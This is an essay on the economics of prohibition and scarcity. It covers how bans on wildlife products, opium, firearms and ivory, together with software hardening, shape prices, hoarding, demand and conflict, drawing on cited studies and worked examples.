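If everybody expects the herd to survive, horn sells for $300. The herd grows by 15 per cent a year, or 105 animals, which is enough to replace the 100 that hunters take. Nobody stores horn, because its price is not rising.

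Now suppose everybody expects extinction. Killing the whole herd would yield enough horn for seven years. The last kilogram would sell for $800, and traders will only hold stock until then if the price climbs by 10 per cent a year along the way. Working backwards gives the price at the start:

P₀ = M / (1 + r)^(S/D) = 800 / 1.1⁷ ≈ $411

Here M is the most that buyers will pay, r is the interest rate, S is the total stock and D is the amount buyers use each year. Since $411 is more than the cost of killing even the last animal, poachers kill them all. Only the expectation has changed, while the herd, the buyers and the law are the same.

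A large population is safe from this kind of hoarding. With 5,000 animals, the stock would last fifty years, and the opening price would have to be below $7, less than the cost of a single hunt.

Slow breeding makes a species more vulnerable because it needs a larger population to meet the same demand. At a natural growth rate of 7 per cent a year, the herd of 700 would add only 49 animals, too few to meet demand, so it would shrink even if nobody hoarded. It would need more than 1,400 animals to supply these buyers indefinitely. Elephants carry a calf for 22 months, and females begin to breed at about ten years old, so hoarders need not worry that a sudden increase in supply will ruin their investment.

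Morcom and Kremer propose remedies that work by changing expectations. A government can commit to tough protection whenever the population falls below some threshold. If nobody would believe such a promise, it may be cheaper to build a stockpile and threaten to sell it. In the example, a government stockpile of 300 kilograms would extend the supply to ten years and cut the opening price to $308, too low to cover the cost of killing the last animals.

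De Alessi (2004) objected that the model considers only government action and ignores private ownership. An owner who earns money from living animals has a reason to guard them, and a higher price strengthens that reason. The objection matters less for elephants that roam across borders than for animals a landowner can fence in.

### What happened to the price of rhino horn after 1977

CITES members listed the white rhino and the three Asian species in Appendix I in 1975 and added the black rhino in 1977. Accounts differ on how much the price of horn then rose. The Wire Science attributes a tenfold rise over two years to the 1977 ban, while an older conservation note, *Selling Rhinos to Extinction*, gives a twentyfold rise in five years.

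Records from individual markets vary even more. *Does CITES work?* ('t Sas-Rolfes, 1997) collects prices from the consuming countries, and *Trade in African Rhino Horn* (1979) gives Kenyan prices for the years before the black rhino ban.

| Market | Price per kilogram at the start | Price per kilogram at the end | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | K£8.24 (1969) | K£44.6 (1976) | 27% |
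| Japan, imports | $75 (1976) | $308 (1978) | 103% |
| South Korea, imports | $49 (1976) | $355 (1979) | 94% |
| Taiwan | $17 (1977) | $477 (1980) | 204% |
| Yemen, wholesale | $764 (1980) | $1,159 (1985) | 9% |

Of these markets, only in Taiwan did the price rise at least tenfold within three years. In Japan it roughly tripled between 1977 and 1979, so "tenfold in two years" is a poor summary of the whole trade. But East Asian prices rose much faster after the listings than Kenyan prices had before them, as one would expect if the ban created a scarcity premium.

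It is harder to say how much of the rise the ban caused. Kenya had at least 18,000 rhinos in 1969 and about 1,500 in 1979, so horn was becoming scarce regardless of the law. Japan and South Korea did not belong to CITES in those years, and their importers could still buy legally. East Asian incomes were also growing quickly.

The average price also depends on the mix of African and Asian horn that traders bought. In 1979 African horn cost about $550 a kilogram wholesale and Asian horn about $9,000. If Asian horn replaced 5 per cent of an all-African shipment, the average price would rise by 77 per cent even if the price of each kind stayed the same.

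The wholesale price of African horn in South-East Asia then stopped climbing and stayed at about $550 for the next few years. At about the same time, the governments of the two largest users of horn for medicine ended imports, Hong Kong in 1979 and Japan in 1980.

The price of rhino horn jumped again later in the decade. Song and Milliken surveyed traditional medicine clinics for *The Rhino Horn Trade in South Korea* at the end of 1988, two and a half years after the country banned all rhino horn imports. Raw horn cost an average of $4,410 a kilogram, up from $1,771 in 1986. Clinics used water buffalo horn for customers who could not afford rhino horn, but most customers did not consider it an equal substitute.

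The timing suggests a scarcity premium, but there were also signs of growing demand. Song and Milliken found horn products in 86 per cent of the Seoul clinics they visited, compared with 51 per cent in the 1986 survey. Their researcher posed as a customer, which may explain some of the increase. Song and Milliken also thought that rising incomes had largely removed the need for cheaper alternatives, and noted similar price rises in Taiwan.

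*Profligate spending exploits wildlife in Taiwan* reports that medicine shops in Taiwan had less than half as much African horn by 1990 as in 1988, yet the average retail price in Taipei had dropped by $439 a kilogram. Demand must have fallen even faster than supply.

Rhino populations collapsed in some countries. Tanzania's black rhinos fell from 3,795 to about 275 between 1981 and 1987. Zimbabwe's rhinos fell from 1,750 in 1987 to 430 in 1992, despite a policy of shooting poachers on sight. 't Sas-Rolfes concludes that the listings fuelled poaching by raising the black-market price.

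But southern white rhinos, whose horn was under the same ban, increased from perhaps 20 animals around 1900 to more than 7,500 by the mid-1990s. South Africa guarded them heavily, and landowners bought them at auction for tourism and trophy hunting. By then a fifth of the country's white rhinos were privately owned, which supports De Alessi's point about ownership. The ban probably raised the reward for killing a rhino, but whether poachers could collect it depended on who guarded the animals.

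### Rosewood, prices and armed conflict

Speculation is easier to see in the rosewood trade. Chinese furniture makers prize these slow-growing hardwoods, but many buyers are investors who don't intend to use the wood and hope to sell it for more. A researcher who interviewed timber importers in Shanghai between 2014 and 2017 writes in The Conversation that prices of the affected species reached record highs as soon as news arrived of new CITES restrictions in 2013, and again after the CITES meetings of 2016 and 2019. Importers called this "the Madagascar phenomenon", after the source of some of the wood.

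Importers' recollections are weak evidence of how much a price changed, but wholesale data also show increases. Pincus (2025), in *Wildlife and Conflict*, compared Chinese wholesale prices before and after CITES decisions on many kinds of wildlife. Restrictions raised prices by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the prices usually vary.

Pincus then divided the world into squares of half a degree, roughly 55 kilometres across at the equator, and mapped where seven groups of animals and 24 groups of trees live. After a restriction, the likelihood of armed conflict in the animals' habitat rose by 2.6 percentage points, or 35 per cent of its usual level. In the trees' habitat it rose by 3.5 points, or 46 per cent.

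Pincus tested whether ivory prices affect conflict by studying two occasions when CITES authorised southern African countries to sell stockpiled ivory. The sales changed the supply without changing the law where most elephants live. After the sales, conflict in elephant habitat became 23 per cent less likely, while a price rise of one standard deviation made it 22 per cent more likely. Two sales are a small basis for such an estimate, since anything else that reduced conflict there in the same years would distort it. But the result agrees with the Mexican evidence in the previous section, where killings rose when cocaine became scarce.

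For trees, the damage came partly from a change in where people cut them. Satellite images showed less felling of restricted trees in African states with strong institutions and more in states with weak ones, where most of the additional conflict also broke out. After CITES members restricted rosewood in 2016, armed groups in places that stood to profit fought farther from their old positions and took more territory. A Mozambican government report describes illegal timber as one source of money for the insurgency that began in the country's north in 2017.

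Total felling still went down. A ban that saves trees but finances militias could count as a success or a failure under the test used here, depending on how one weighs forest protection against armed conflict. Pincus proposes restricting trade only in states that can enforce the rules and have little of the resource left. This would make the wood less scarce and leave less money to fight over, but it would also allow trade from the countries that supervise it worst.

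### The Taliban's opium ban

The largest recent test is the Taliban's April 2022 ban on opium poppy. It came shortly before that year's harvest, which the Taliban largely let farmers finish. Farmers who did not need the money at once could store their opium.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported that opium prices soared after the announcement of the ban. Farmers' income from opium more than tripled, from $425 million in 2021 to about $1.4 billion in 2022. The ban took full effect with the next harvest.

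| UNODC estimates | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land under poppy (hectares) | 233,000 | 10,800 | 12,800 | 10,200 |
| Opium produced (tonnes) | 6,200 | 333 | 433 | 296 |

Opium rose from an average of about $100 a kilogram before the ban to around $730 in the first half of 2024. A trader's stored tonne therefore rose in value from about $100,000 to about $730,000, while a farmer who had sold everything at harvest and obeyed the ban had nothing left to sell. Farmers' total income from opium fell by more than 90% in 2023, to $110 million.

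UNODC estimated that Afghans held stocks of 13,200 tonnes at the end of 2022, more than two years of production at the old rate and enough to meet demand for Afghan opiates until 2027. These stocks help explain why a 95 per cent fall in production did not immediately cause a heroin shortage in Europe. The ban's first effect was therefore to transfer wealth to those who had stored the most, chiefly large traders and exporters.

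In 2025 the price fell to about $570, although the harvest was smaller than the year before. Scarcity alone does not easily explain this fall. Holders may have been selling their stocks, or buyers may have turned to other countries' opium or to synthetic drugs. But three years after the ban, the price was still more than five times its old level, so the premium has lasted much longer than the one on methamphetamine in 1995.

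### When factories can beat the deadline

A ban on factory-made goods can have the opposite result, because manufacturers can increase output before it takes effect. In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic firearms, which the law called assault weapons, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. Owners could keep and resell any that already existed.

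Koper and Roth (2002), in *The Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapon Ban on Gun Markets*, found that the usual speculation raised prices of the affected guns by roughly half while Congress was debating the law, as dealers and collectors bet that the guns would become rare. But manufacturers also responded to the higher prices. They made about 204,000 of the main affected models in 1994, compared with an average of about 91,000 a year over the previous five years.

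Those roughly 113,000 extra guns brought prices back to their earlier levels soon after the ban began, and speculators who had bought at the peak lost money. Manufacturers also introduced legal versions without the prohibited features, so buyers who wanted something similar did not need an old gun.

The surge left more of these guns in the country than there would have been without the long debate. Yet police requests to trace assault weapons found in crimes fell by about 20 per cent in 1995. Koper and Roth thought that, at least for a while, dealers and collectors held much of the new stock and it did not reach criminals.

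### China closes its ivory market

Most of the bans discussed so far restricted new supply but left someone free to sell existing stock. China, by contrast, announced at the end of 2016 that it would close its legal ivory market, and during 2017 it shut the government-licensed factories and shops that carved and sold ivory.

Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, cite wholesale prices in China of $2,572 a kilogram in 2014, $1,000 in 2017 and $1,500 in 2020. The price fell by 61 per cent as the ban approached, then rose by 50 per cent, which left it 42 per cent below its 2014 level.

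The Conversation explains the fall by what holders expected. If a treaty stops imports, an investor in Shanghai can still sell old stock to local buyers, and the stock becomes more valuable. But if the government is about to close the shops, the investor may soon have nobody to sell to. In the example at the start of this section, traders who expected horn to fetch $80 in two years instead of $180 would pay only $66 for it today. Anyone holding a large stock would try to sell before others did.

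Demand may also have been falling for other reasons. President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption, which began in 2013, made it risky to give officials expensive presents. Rosewood importers estimated that the campaign had cut their sales by 30 to 50 per cent, and ivory was a similar kind of gift. The series has no price between 2014 and 2017, so we cannot tell how much of the fall in price came before the announcement.

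To explain the later prices, Midgette and Gore suggest that the closure may have coincided with shrinking demand, or that the remaining customers may have been willing to pay more to cover sellers' greater risks. Both could be true, with a new scarcity premium raising the price after 2017 in a much smaller market. They also warn that the price changes could be noise, because there are few sales and the data are poor.

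The fall was probably real, because a separate set of prices also fell. Poachers in Kenya received about $190 a kilogram in 2014 and $52 in 2018. The only evidence for the rebound is a single later figure.

An earlier ban also lowered the price of ivory. When CITES members moved the African elephant to Appendix I in 1989, the campaign around the vote turned many Western buyers against ivory. 't Sas-Rolfes, a critic of trade bans, reports that demand in Europe and North America effectively collapsed and that the price fell substantially.

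The evidence on whether lower ivory prices reduce poaching is mixed. Hauenstein and colleagues estimated in *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty, national corruption and global ivory price* (2019) that poachers killed over 10 per cent of elephants a year at the peak in 2011 and less than 4 per cent in 2017. They found that poaching rose and fell with the price of ivory, but that differences between places had more to do with poverty and corruption. Midgette and Gore see no strong evidence that recent price changes track poaching. The decline began before China closed its ivory market, so the closure cannot have started it, though it may have helped it to continue.

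### Trade in species that a ban leaves out

Buyers who cannot get one species may accept another. After the 1989 ivory ban, demand grew for hippo teeth, which could harm hippos, and people in northern Siberia dug up the tusks of extinct mammoths to sell. Kubo and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in Japan, where trade moved to unprotected species after the government banned sales of protected ones.

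Illegal sellers earn less when buyers have a substitute, as in the Easton example. In wildlife markets, though, the substitute is often another animal that poachers can wipe out. Counting only the species named in a ban would then make the ban look more successful than it was.

Even for the named species, the record is mixed. Emory University (2022) described a study that linked CITES bans to better conservation status among mammals and worse status among reptiles. Scientists were up to 42.6 per cent more likely to rate a reptile as endangered or worse if trade in it was banned. Only two of the reptiles, the American and saltwater crocodiles, improved after a ban. Part of the link between bans and worse status may arise because governments are most likely to ban trade in a species that is already heading for extinction.

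## When a restriction makes people want the thing more

Some restrictions may make people want a good more, as well as raising its price through smugglers' costs and hoarders' speculation, which can happen without anyone liking the good more. Economists draw demand as a curve showing how much buyers would buy at each price. A rise in sellers' costs only moves buyers along the curve, but when people want more of the good at every price, the whole curve shifts outward.

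Suppose a novel sells 800 copies a week at $10, and each $1 increase in price reduces weekly sales by 20 copies. The government bans it, and booksellers sell it secretly at $20 to cover their risk. If readers' tastes stay the same, sales fall to 600. If the scandal adds 300 buyers at every price, sales rise to 900, and weekly spending rises from $8,000 to $18,000. With only 150 extra buyers, sales would be 750, still fewer copies than before the ban.

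The price stays at $20 here because printers can always supply more copies. If sellers had only 600 copies a week, the 300 extra buyers would push the price to $35. So a taste for forbidden things raises the price mainly when supply cannot grow, as with a rare plant.

If price and quantity both increase after a restriction, demand has probably grown, though higher incomes or a new fashion could be the reason. The restriction itself could be responsible in three main ways. Owning something rare can bring status, people may resist losing a freedom, and buyers may take secrecy or a ban as a sign of quality.

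### Buyers who pay for rarity

Hunting alone should rarely wipe out a species, because the last animals cost too much to find. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, showed how buyers who prize rarity could remove this protection. Their model follows the number of animals, x, and the amount of hunting, E:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qEx

dE/dt = αE(pqx − c)

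In the first equation, r is the natural growth rate, K is the largest population the habitat can support, and q is the share of the population that one day's hunting catches. In the second, p is the price of an animal, c is the cost of a day's hunting, and α is how quickly hunters respond to profit. Hunting increases while a day's catch sells for more than the day costs. Catching one animal costs c/(qx), which grows without limit as the population shrinks.

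If the price of an animal is fixed, hunting stops being profitable as the species becomes rarer, and the species survives. Courchamp and colleagues let the price rise with rarity. Hunting can then cause extinction, but only if the price exceeds the cost of a catch when few animals remain. This condition is p(x) > c/(qx) for small x, where x is the number of animals alive, p(x) is the price of one animal, c is the cost of a day's hunting, and q is the fraction of living animals caught in a day. The invented figures below assume that c is $90 and q is 1/1000.

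| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Price if buyers value rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $90 | $204 |
| 400 | $225 | $225 |
| 100 | $900 | $600 |
| 50 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 20 | $4,500 | $10,200 |

Hunting stops being profitable once the herd falls to 400 animals. If disease then cuts the herd to 100, it can recover, because an animal still costs more to find than it sells for. Below 50, the price is higher than the cost, and every kill makes the next one more profitable. Buyers in this example value rarity at every herd size, but their taste for it threatens the species only when the herd is already very small.

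A ban can raise both the cost of hunting a species and the price it sells for. Patrols make hunting more expensive, which protects the animals. But some wildlife traders believe that an official endangered listing proves a species is rare, and so makes it worth more.

Fair evidence suggests that rare species cost more. Courchamp and colleagues found that rarer butterflies from Papua New Guinea sold for more, even after they allowed for wingspan. Hunting companies also charged more for rarer wild sheep and goats of a given trophy size. The rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.34, so the rarer of two butterflies or trophies cost more in roughly two-thirds of pairs.

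A shrinking catch raises the price even if tastes never change, so these prices do not establish that buyers want rarity for its own sake. White abalone, a Californian shellfish, became much more expensive as catches fell between 1972 and 1992, but an ordinary move along the demand curve would produce the same result. Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge that a true test would have to follow a species' demand curve as the species became rarer, which they consider infeasible.

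The medicinal flower *Geranium thunbergii* provides a neater comparison. In western Japan the white form is rare and people think it works better, while in eastern Japan the red form is rare and people prefer that. The only source for this is one colleague's personal communication. Angulo and Courchamp later wrote that people's preference for rarity had been assumed but not demonstrated, and they tested it with online slideshows of rare and common species. Visitors were more likely to choose the rare species and waited longer to see them, but waiting for a photograph is a much smaller sacrifice than buying one of the last animals.

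The Chinese bahaba, a fish whose swim bladder is used as a traditional medicine, comes closer to meeting the model's condition. In the 1990s, 100 to 200 boats still hunted it, although fishers caught fewer than six a year. One large bladder had sold for $64,000 in the 1980s. But if the boats could sell other fish from the same trips, looking for bahaba would have cost little extra, and fishers could have caught the last ones even if the price wasn't extreme.

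Courchamp and colleagues also looked for increases in illegal trade when CITES moved species into its strictest category. Of 89 species with recorded illegal trade, 23 had a marked peak within a year of the change. If each species had one peak at a random time in a thirty-year record, about nine peaks would fall in that window. The excess suggests the change contributed to the peaks, but traders who knew the ban was coming could have been stockpiling, as in the previous section, even if no buyer wanted the species more.

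### The feedback loop in threatened plants and pangolins

Midgette and Gore proposed a similar loop in August 2026 under the name AD NOXA, short for "accelerating demand for novel or exclusive assets". Demand for a species reduces its population, the growing rarity makes owning one more exclusive, and demand rises again. They suggest that some wildlife products may be Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises because a high price confers status.

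Their most suggestive evidence concerns succulents, fleshy plants that collectors smuggle out of South Africa. Critically endangered species cost three to five times as much as less threatened ones. Threatened species cost $1.25–2.50 a plant in data published in 1998 and $7–12 in data published in 2023. South African authorities seized 58,779 plants in 2019 and 1,129,870 in 2023.

One would expect price and quantity to rise together if demand had grown. But the police may also have searched harder, and collectors could have taken up succulents for reasons unrelated to their legal status. The price comparison is also flawed because it converts rand to dollars at a single rate of 20 to one. South African consumer prices more than tripled over those 25 years, so if the original figures were in rand and nobody adjusted them, inflation accounts for much of the increase.

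Pangolins are mammals whose scales are used in Chinese medicine. Midgette and Gore report that pangolin trafficking and prices appeared to grow rapidly after CITES listed all eight species in Appendix I in 2017. The growth was temporary, and recent estimates suggest that the market shrank considerably after the pandemic. The listing also coincided with a campaign that called pangolins the "world's most trafficked mammal", so the publicity, rather than the ban, could have attracted buyers.

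Midgette and Gore think changes in the price of pangolin scales may have surprisingly little effect on poaching, because many hunters earn more from the meat and catch pangolins opportunistically. A poacher in Nigeria receives perhaps $5 to $10 for a kilogram of scales that sells for $450 to $650 in illegal markets in Vietnam and China. If Midgette and Gore are right, a rise in demand among wealthy buyers might not kill many more pangolins, but a fall in demand wouldn't save many either.

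They describe the patterns behind their hypothesis as "correlational rather than causal". The loop is a reasonable idea about collectors' markets, but there is little evidence so far that bans start it.

### What rhino horn users say they would pay

Vietnamese users mix powdered rhino horn with water and share it at parties with business associates, often as a hangover treatment. Dang Vu and Nielsen, in *Understanding utilitarian and hedonic values determining the demand for rhino horn*, found it difficult to separate this medical use from the wish to project business success.

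Hanley, Sheremet and colleagues, in *The Allure of the Illegal*, interviewed 857 people in Vietnam who had bought rhino horn or might buy it. Each person chose eight times between two kinds of horn and buying neither. Half were asked to imagine that trade was legal, and the other half to assume that it remained illegal. For 100 grams of horn from a killed wild rhino of a common species, people would pay an estimated $11,910 under legal trade and $19,890 under illegal trade.

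The gap may exist because illegality itself attracts buyers, as the paper's title suggests, or because people who imagined a legal market expected horn to be cheaper there. Both estimates also exceed $9,600, the highest price in any of the choices, so they are reliable only if the statistical model holds at prices nobody was asked about. Among the 154 people who had bought horn, the difference between the legal and illegal scenarios was not statistically significant for any of the six products.

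The same experiment gives little support to the idea that users want rare horn. The estimated value was $19,830 for horn from very rare species and $19,890 for horn from common ones. Past buyers valued the very rare horn about 14 per cent more, but the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the difference.

Dang Vu, Nielsen and Jacobsen (2021), in *Conserving rhinos by legal trade*, found a strong preference for legal rhino horn. They asked 345 people in Hanoi who used horn or intended to use it to choose between horns that could be legal or illegal. On average, people would pay an extra 46.3 million dong (about $2,000) for 100 grams if the horn was legal. Midgette and Gore correctly cite this experiment as evidence that legality matters more than price, but these buyers wanted to avoid illegal horn.

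The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. A buyer choosing between legal and illegal horn in the same market has good reason to prefer legal horn, which carries less risk of punishment and is less likely to be fake. The same buyer might still value horn less if anyone could buy it. Neither experiment shows that the present ban created the demand.

Wealthier users cared less about whether horn was legal. The group with higher incomes and more urgent medical needs, 40 per cent of the sample, would pay an estimated 23 million dong more for legal horn than for illegal horn, and 115 million more for wild horn than for farmed. These users seem to want wild horn enough to keep buying it illegally if legal sellers cannot supply it.

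Demand for horn also looked elastic, which would limit how much sellers could gain from scarcity. A 1 per cent rise in the price of one horn reduced the chance that someone chose it by 1.5 per cent. But this figure includes people who switched to the other horn on offer, so demand for rhino horn as a whole could be much less elastic.

### Censored speeches and warning labels

In psychology, *reactance* is the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away. Worchel, Arnold and Baker found in *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (1975) that students who learned a censor had stopped them from hearing a speech wanted to hear it more, and their opinions moved towards the speaker's position.

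Warnings and age limits can have a similar effect. *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (Bushman and Stack, 1996) found that warning labels increased interest in violent television programmes, whereas labels that only described the content did not. Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues (2009) gave 310 Dutch children and teenagers descriptions of video games with different age and content labels. Restrictive labels made the games more attractive, even to children of seven and eight.

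Labels can also make people want a product less. Christenson (1992) found that adolescents liked music less when the album carried a parental advisory label. People learn from a warning both that somebody disapproves of a product and what it contains, and some will dislike the contents.

These experiments mostly measured what people said they wanted, and saying so took no effort. A teenager who rates a forbidden game higher may still not try to get it.

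### Secrecy as a sign of quality

Restricting a good can also make it seem better. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how Americans judge information about foreign policy. An article about the research, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), gives the samples and scores for two of the experiments.

In the first study, 97 people recruited online advised on whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each, and the researchers varied which fact was labelled secret. Average support was 3.01 out of 5 when the favourable fact was labelled secret and 2.53 when the unfavourable one was.

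In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers about a sale of military aircraft. Only one of the papers appeared to have been secret. Students rated the National Security Council paper 8 out of 11 when it seemed to have been classified and 6.89 when it seemed to have always been public. In the third experiment, people again rated a secret document higher, and they also thought better of decisions based on secret information.

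The researchers argued in The New York Times that people inflate the value of information simply because it is secret. The differences are large enough to matter, but the samples were small, and nobody had to pay for the documents. Treating secrecy as a clue to importance is also sensible, since officials have more reason to hide important information than trivia. It becomes a mistake when officials classify nearly everything. An AI company that withholds a model as too dangerous gives outsiders a similar reason to believe the model is powerful.

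Visible secrecy can also make people trust a document less. Nyhan (2021), working with Dartmouth undergraduates, gave people documents that contradicted a conspiracy theory, either complete or with passages apparently blacked out. The complete documents reduced belief in the conspiracy, while the redacted ones had a smaller effect or none. The result held in a replication and did not depend on how prone people were to conspiracy theories. Both lines of research make sense if readers assume that whatever officials hide must be important, because they would then think better of a secret report and be suspicious of a blacked-out sentence.

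### Two tests of internet censorship in China

Government censorship does not reliably make people want what it blocks. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave students in Beijing free access to an uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half did not use it, and almost none of those who did spent time reading blocked foreign news.

So the cost of getting around censorship cannot have been the main thing keeping students from blocked news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read it, partly with paid quizzes, those students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. This suggests that many of them had not known what they were missing, or why they should care.

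In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which many people in China already used. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of people to get virtual private networks (VPNs), which route internet traffic around blocks. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. People who had shown little interest in politics began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists.

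Both findings can be true because Instagram's users were losing something they already enjoyed. They had friends and photographs on the service, which gave them an immediate reason to learn how to reach it. The students had grown up without the blocked news sites and had never formed a habit of reading them.

The Instagram episode can be explained without reactance. Even if people wanted Instagram only as much as before, some would have gone to the trouble of using a VPN, while others would have given up. Once people had a VPN, they could read other banned material with almost no extra effort. A restriction can therefore reduce the use of its target while increasing the use of things that were already banned.

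### When disapproval reduces demand

A ban can also make people want a good less. Fischer, an economist whose 2004 model Dang Vu and colleagues discuss, calls this *stigma*, meaning that buyers enjoy a product less because its trade is illegal or cruel. In the novel example, if shame or respect for the law removed 400 buyers at every price, sales at $20 would fall to 200 instead of 600.

When sellers already hold a large stock, stigma can lower the price even as the law becomes stricter. This may have happened with ivory after the 1989 ban and before China closed its market. Buyers with the weakest interest leave first, so those who remain may look unusually devoted. Anyone comparing the average buyer before and after a ban could mistake this change in who is buying for reactance, even if nobody's taste had changed.

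Easing a restriction can also increase demand by removing stigma. Midgette and Gore report that ivory prices and seizures spiked in the six years after the 2008 sale of stockpiled African ivory to China and Japan, and they treat this as support for their feedback loop. But the sale made ivory more plentiful, which should have made it less appealing to buyers who wanted something exclusive. If the sale did increase demand, a likelier reason is that it made buying ivory seem respectable again. Pincus's evidence that conflict in elephant habitat fell after such sales fits poorly with either account.

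Dang Vu and colleagues saw very little stigma around rhino horn, since most people in their experiment chose to buy it whether it was legal or not. But they interviewed only users and people who intended to become users. Hanley and colleagues likewise left out anyone who said they would definitely never buy horn. Both groups could have missed the people stigma had deterred most.

The law can only discourage people who know about it. *Understanding why consumers in China switch between wild, farmed, and synthetic bear bile products* surveyed 1,421 people and classed 34 per cent as "law-abiding consumers", who were more likely to know that wild bile was illegal. Of the 345 people in Hanoi who used rhino horn or intended to, only 23 said they knew that Vietnamese law forbids storing more than 50 grams of it.

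## Safer software and the price of zero-day exploits

Unlike cocaine and ivory, which governments ban, zero-day exploits are scarce mainly because software companies repair flaws and build barriers around the ones they have missed, a practice known as *hardening*. The exploits that still work can sell for more because they are scarce. Many are sold through *exploit brokers*, companies that buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them, mostly to governments.

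### What an exploit buyer pays for

Finding a flaw is only the first step. The seller must then find out whether an attacker can do anything useful with it, according to DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government. The attack also has to work reliably, on as many versions of the product as possible, without alerting the target. Testing all this takes time, and the software's maker may repair the flaw before it is finished.

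Buyers also pay for exclusivity, because each additional user of an exploit makes it more likely that somebody will notice an attack and report the flaw. But a buyer cannot check whether a seller has kept a promise of exclusivity. If the same flaw turns up elsewhere, another researcher may have found it independently, or the seller may have sold it twice.

The price of an exploit can depend heavily on the terms of sale, as one early deal shows. In 2007, the security researcher Charlie Miller published an account of trying to sell a Linux exploit to American agencies. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, one agency offered $10,000 for the exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and paid $50,000 for it after the two sides dropped that condition.

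### Why hardening raises the price

An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work to develop. Modern systems have several barriers, and one flaw is often not enough to get past them all, so sellers combine several exploits into a *chain*, in which each one gets past a different barrier. The chain stops working when the maker repairs any of the flaws it relies on.

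Suppose that finding and exploiting one flaw takes six months and costs $150,000, and that a flaw lasts three years on average before somebody repairs it. If one flaw is enough for an attack, a year of access costs $50,000. After hardening, an attack needs three flaws and costs $450,000 to build. If repairs come at random, the first of the three will come after one year on average, so a year of access now costs $450,000. In general,

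cost per working year = nc ÷ (T/n) = n²c/T

where n is the number of flaws in the chain, c is the cost of each and T is the average life of a flaw. Tripling the number of flaws makes access nine times as expensive.

Sellers can limit their losses by replacing only the flaw that no longer works. In the example, one of the three flaws needs replacing each year on average, so upkeep costs $150,000 a year instead of $450,000. This helps explain why exploit contracts often include payments for later support.

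Exploit lifetimes vary widely. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study of real zero-day exploits, found that the underlying flaws can survive for years. Anyone who already holds such an exploit gains when hardening makes new ones more difficult to build, much as owners of old ivory or opium gain from a ban on new supply.

A higher price does not quickly attract more skilled workers either. Several experts DeSombre Bernsen interviewed thought that thousands of people worldwide could find and exploit a zero-day flaw, but that only a few hundred could learn to do it well.

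Brokers' mark-ups, which are unrelated to hardening, make up some of the price. A hacker without government connections usually has to sell through a broker, who may sell to another broker. Brokers quoted in *Confirmed Historical Prices* put their commission at around 15 to 17 per cent, but buyers told DeSombre Bernsen of very high mark-ups after several resales. In one deal for finished spyware, the Israeli company NSO Group sold its phone-hacking system to a reseller for $5.5 million, and the reseller charged Ghana's communications authority $8 million, or 45 per cent more.

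### How governments respond to higher prices

An intelligence agency that wants the contents of one person's phone can't substitute someone else's. In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 to get into a single iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. When the information matters this much, a higher price may hardly affect the decision to buy.

But agencies have budgets, and a fixed budget limits how much sellers can gain. The National Security Agency (NSA) had $25.1 million for secret purchases of software flaws in 2013. That would buy 251 exploits at $100,000 each, but only 25 at $1 million. If the agency always spends the whole sum, the elasticity of demand is exactly −1, and higher prices reduce the number of exploits it buys without increasing sellers' revenue. Demand becomes inelastic if officials respond to higher prices by asking for more money, which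 they may well do when a rival government is also buying.

Some governments make do with cheaper attacks. DeSombre Bernsen reports that China keeps using an exploit after the flaw becomes public, when the exploit is known as an *n-day*. It still works against anyone who has not installed the patch. American agencies insist on accuracy and stealth, which pushes them towards the most expensive exploits.

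Criminals have even more substitutes. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20 per cent of breaches, by abusing credentials in 22 per cent, and by phishing in 16 per cent. A gang that only wants to extort money from some company has little reason to pay millions for an exploit if a stolen password will get it in.

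### How far offers have risen

Published offers for exploits have risen enormously since 2012.

| Year and source | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Forbes price survey | $100,000–250,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $80,000–200,000 |
| 2015, the broker Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2024, the broker Crowdfense | $5–7 million | up to $5 million | up to $3 million |

The highest offer for an iPhone exploit rose 28-fold in twelve years, or about 32 per cent a year. The annual rise was about 45 per cent for Android and about 25 per cent for Chrome.

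These rates overstate how much the price of any one product rose. The 2012 survey gave a price range for an exploit against each system, while the later lists advertised top prices for complete chains of exploits that take over a device. The rates therefore reflect both higher prices and stricter requirements for what the exploits must do.

Hardening also can't explain every jump. In November 2015, Zerodium launched with a standing offer of $500,000 for an iPhone exploit chain and a temporary one of $1 million. By September 2016, it had raised the standing offer to $1.5 million. iPhones did not become three times as hard to attack in ten months. As a new broker, Zerodium may have wanted publicity, or its customers may have wanted iPhone exploits more than it had expected.

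Still, Pesoli and colleagues report that people in the trade told TechCrunch prices had multiplied because attacks had become more complex and took longer to build. Sellers have an interest in saying so, but the longer exploit chains support this explanation.

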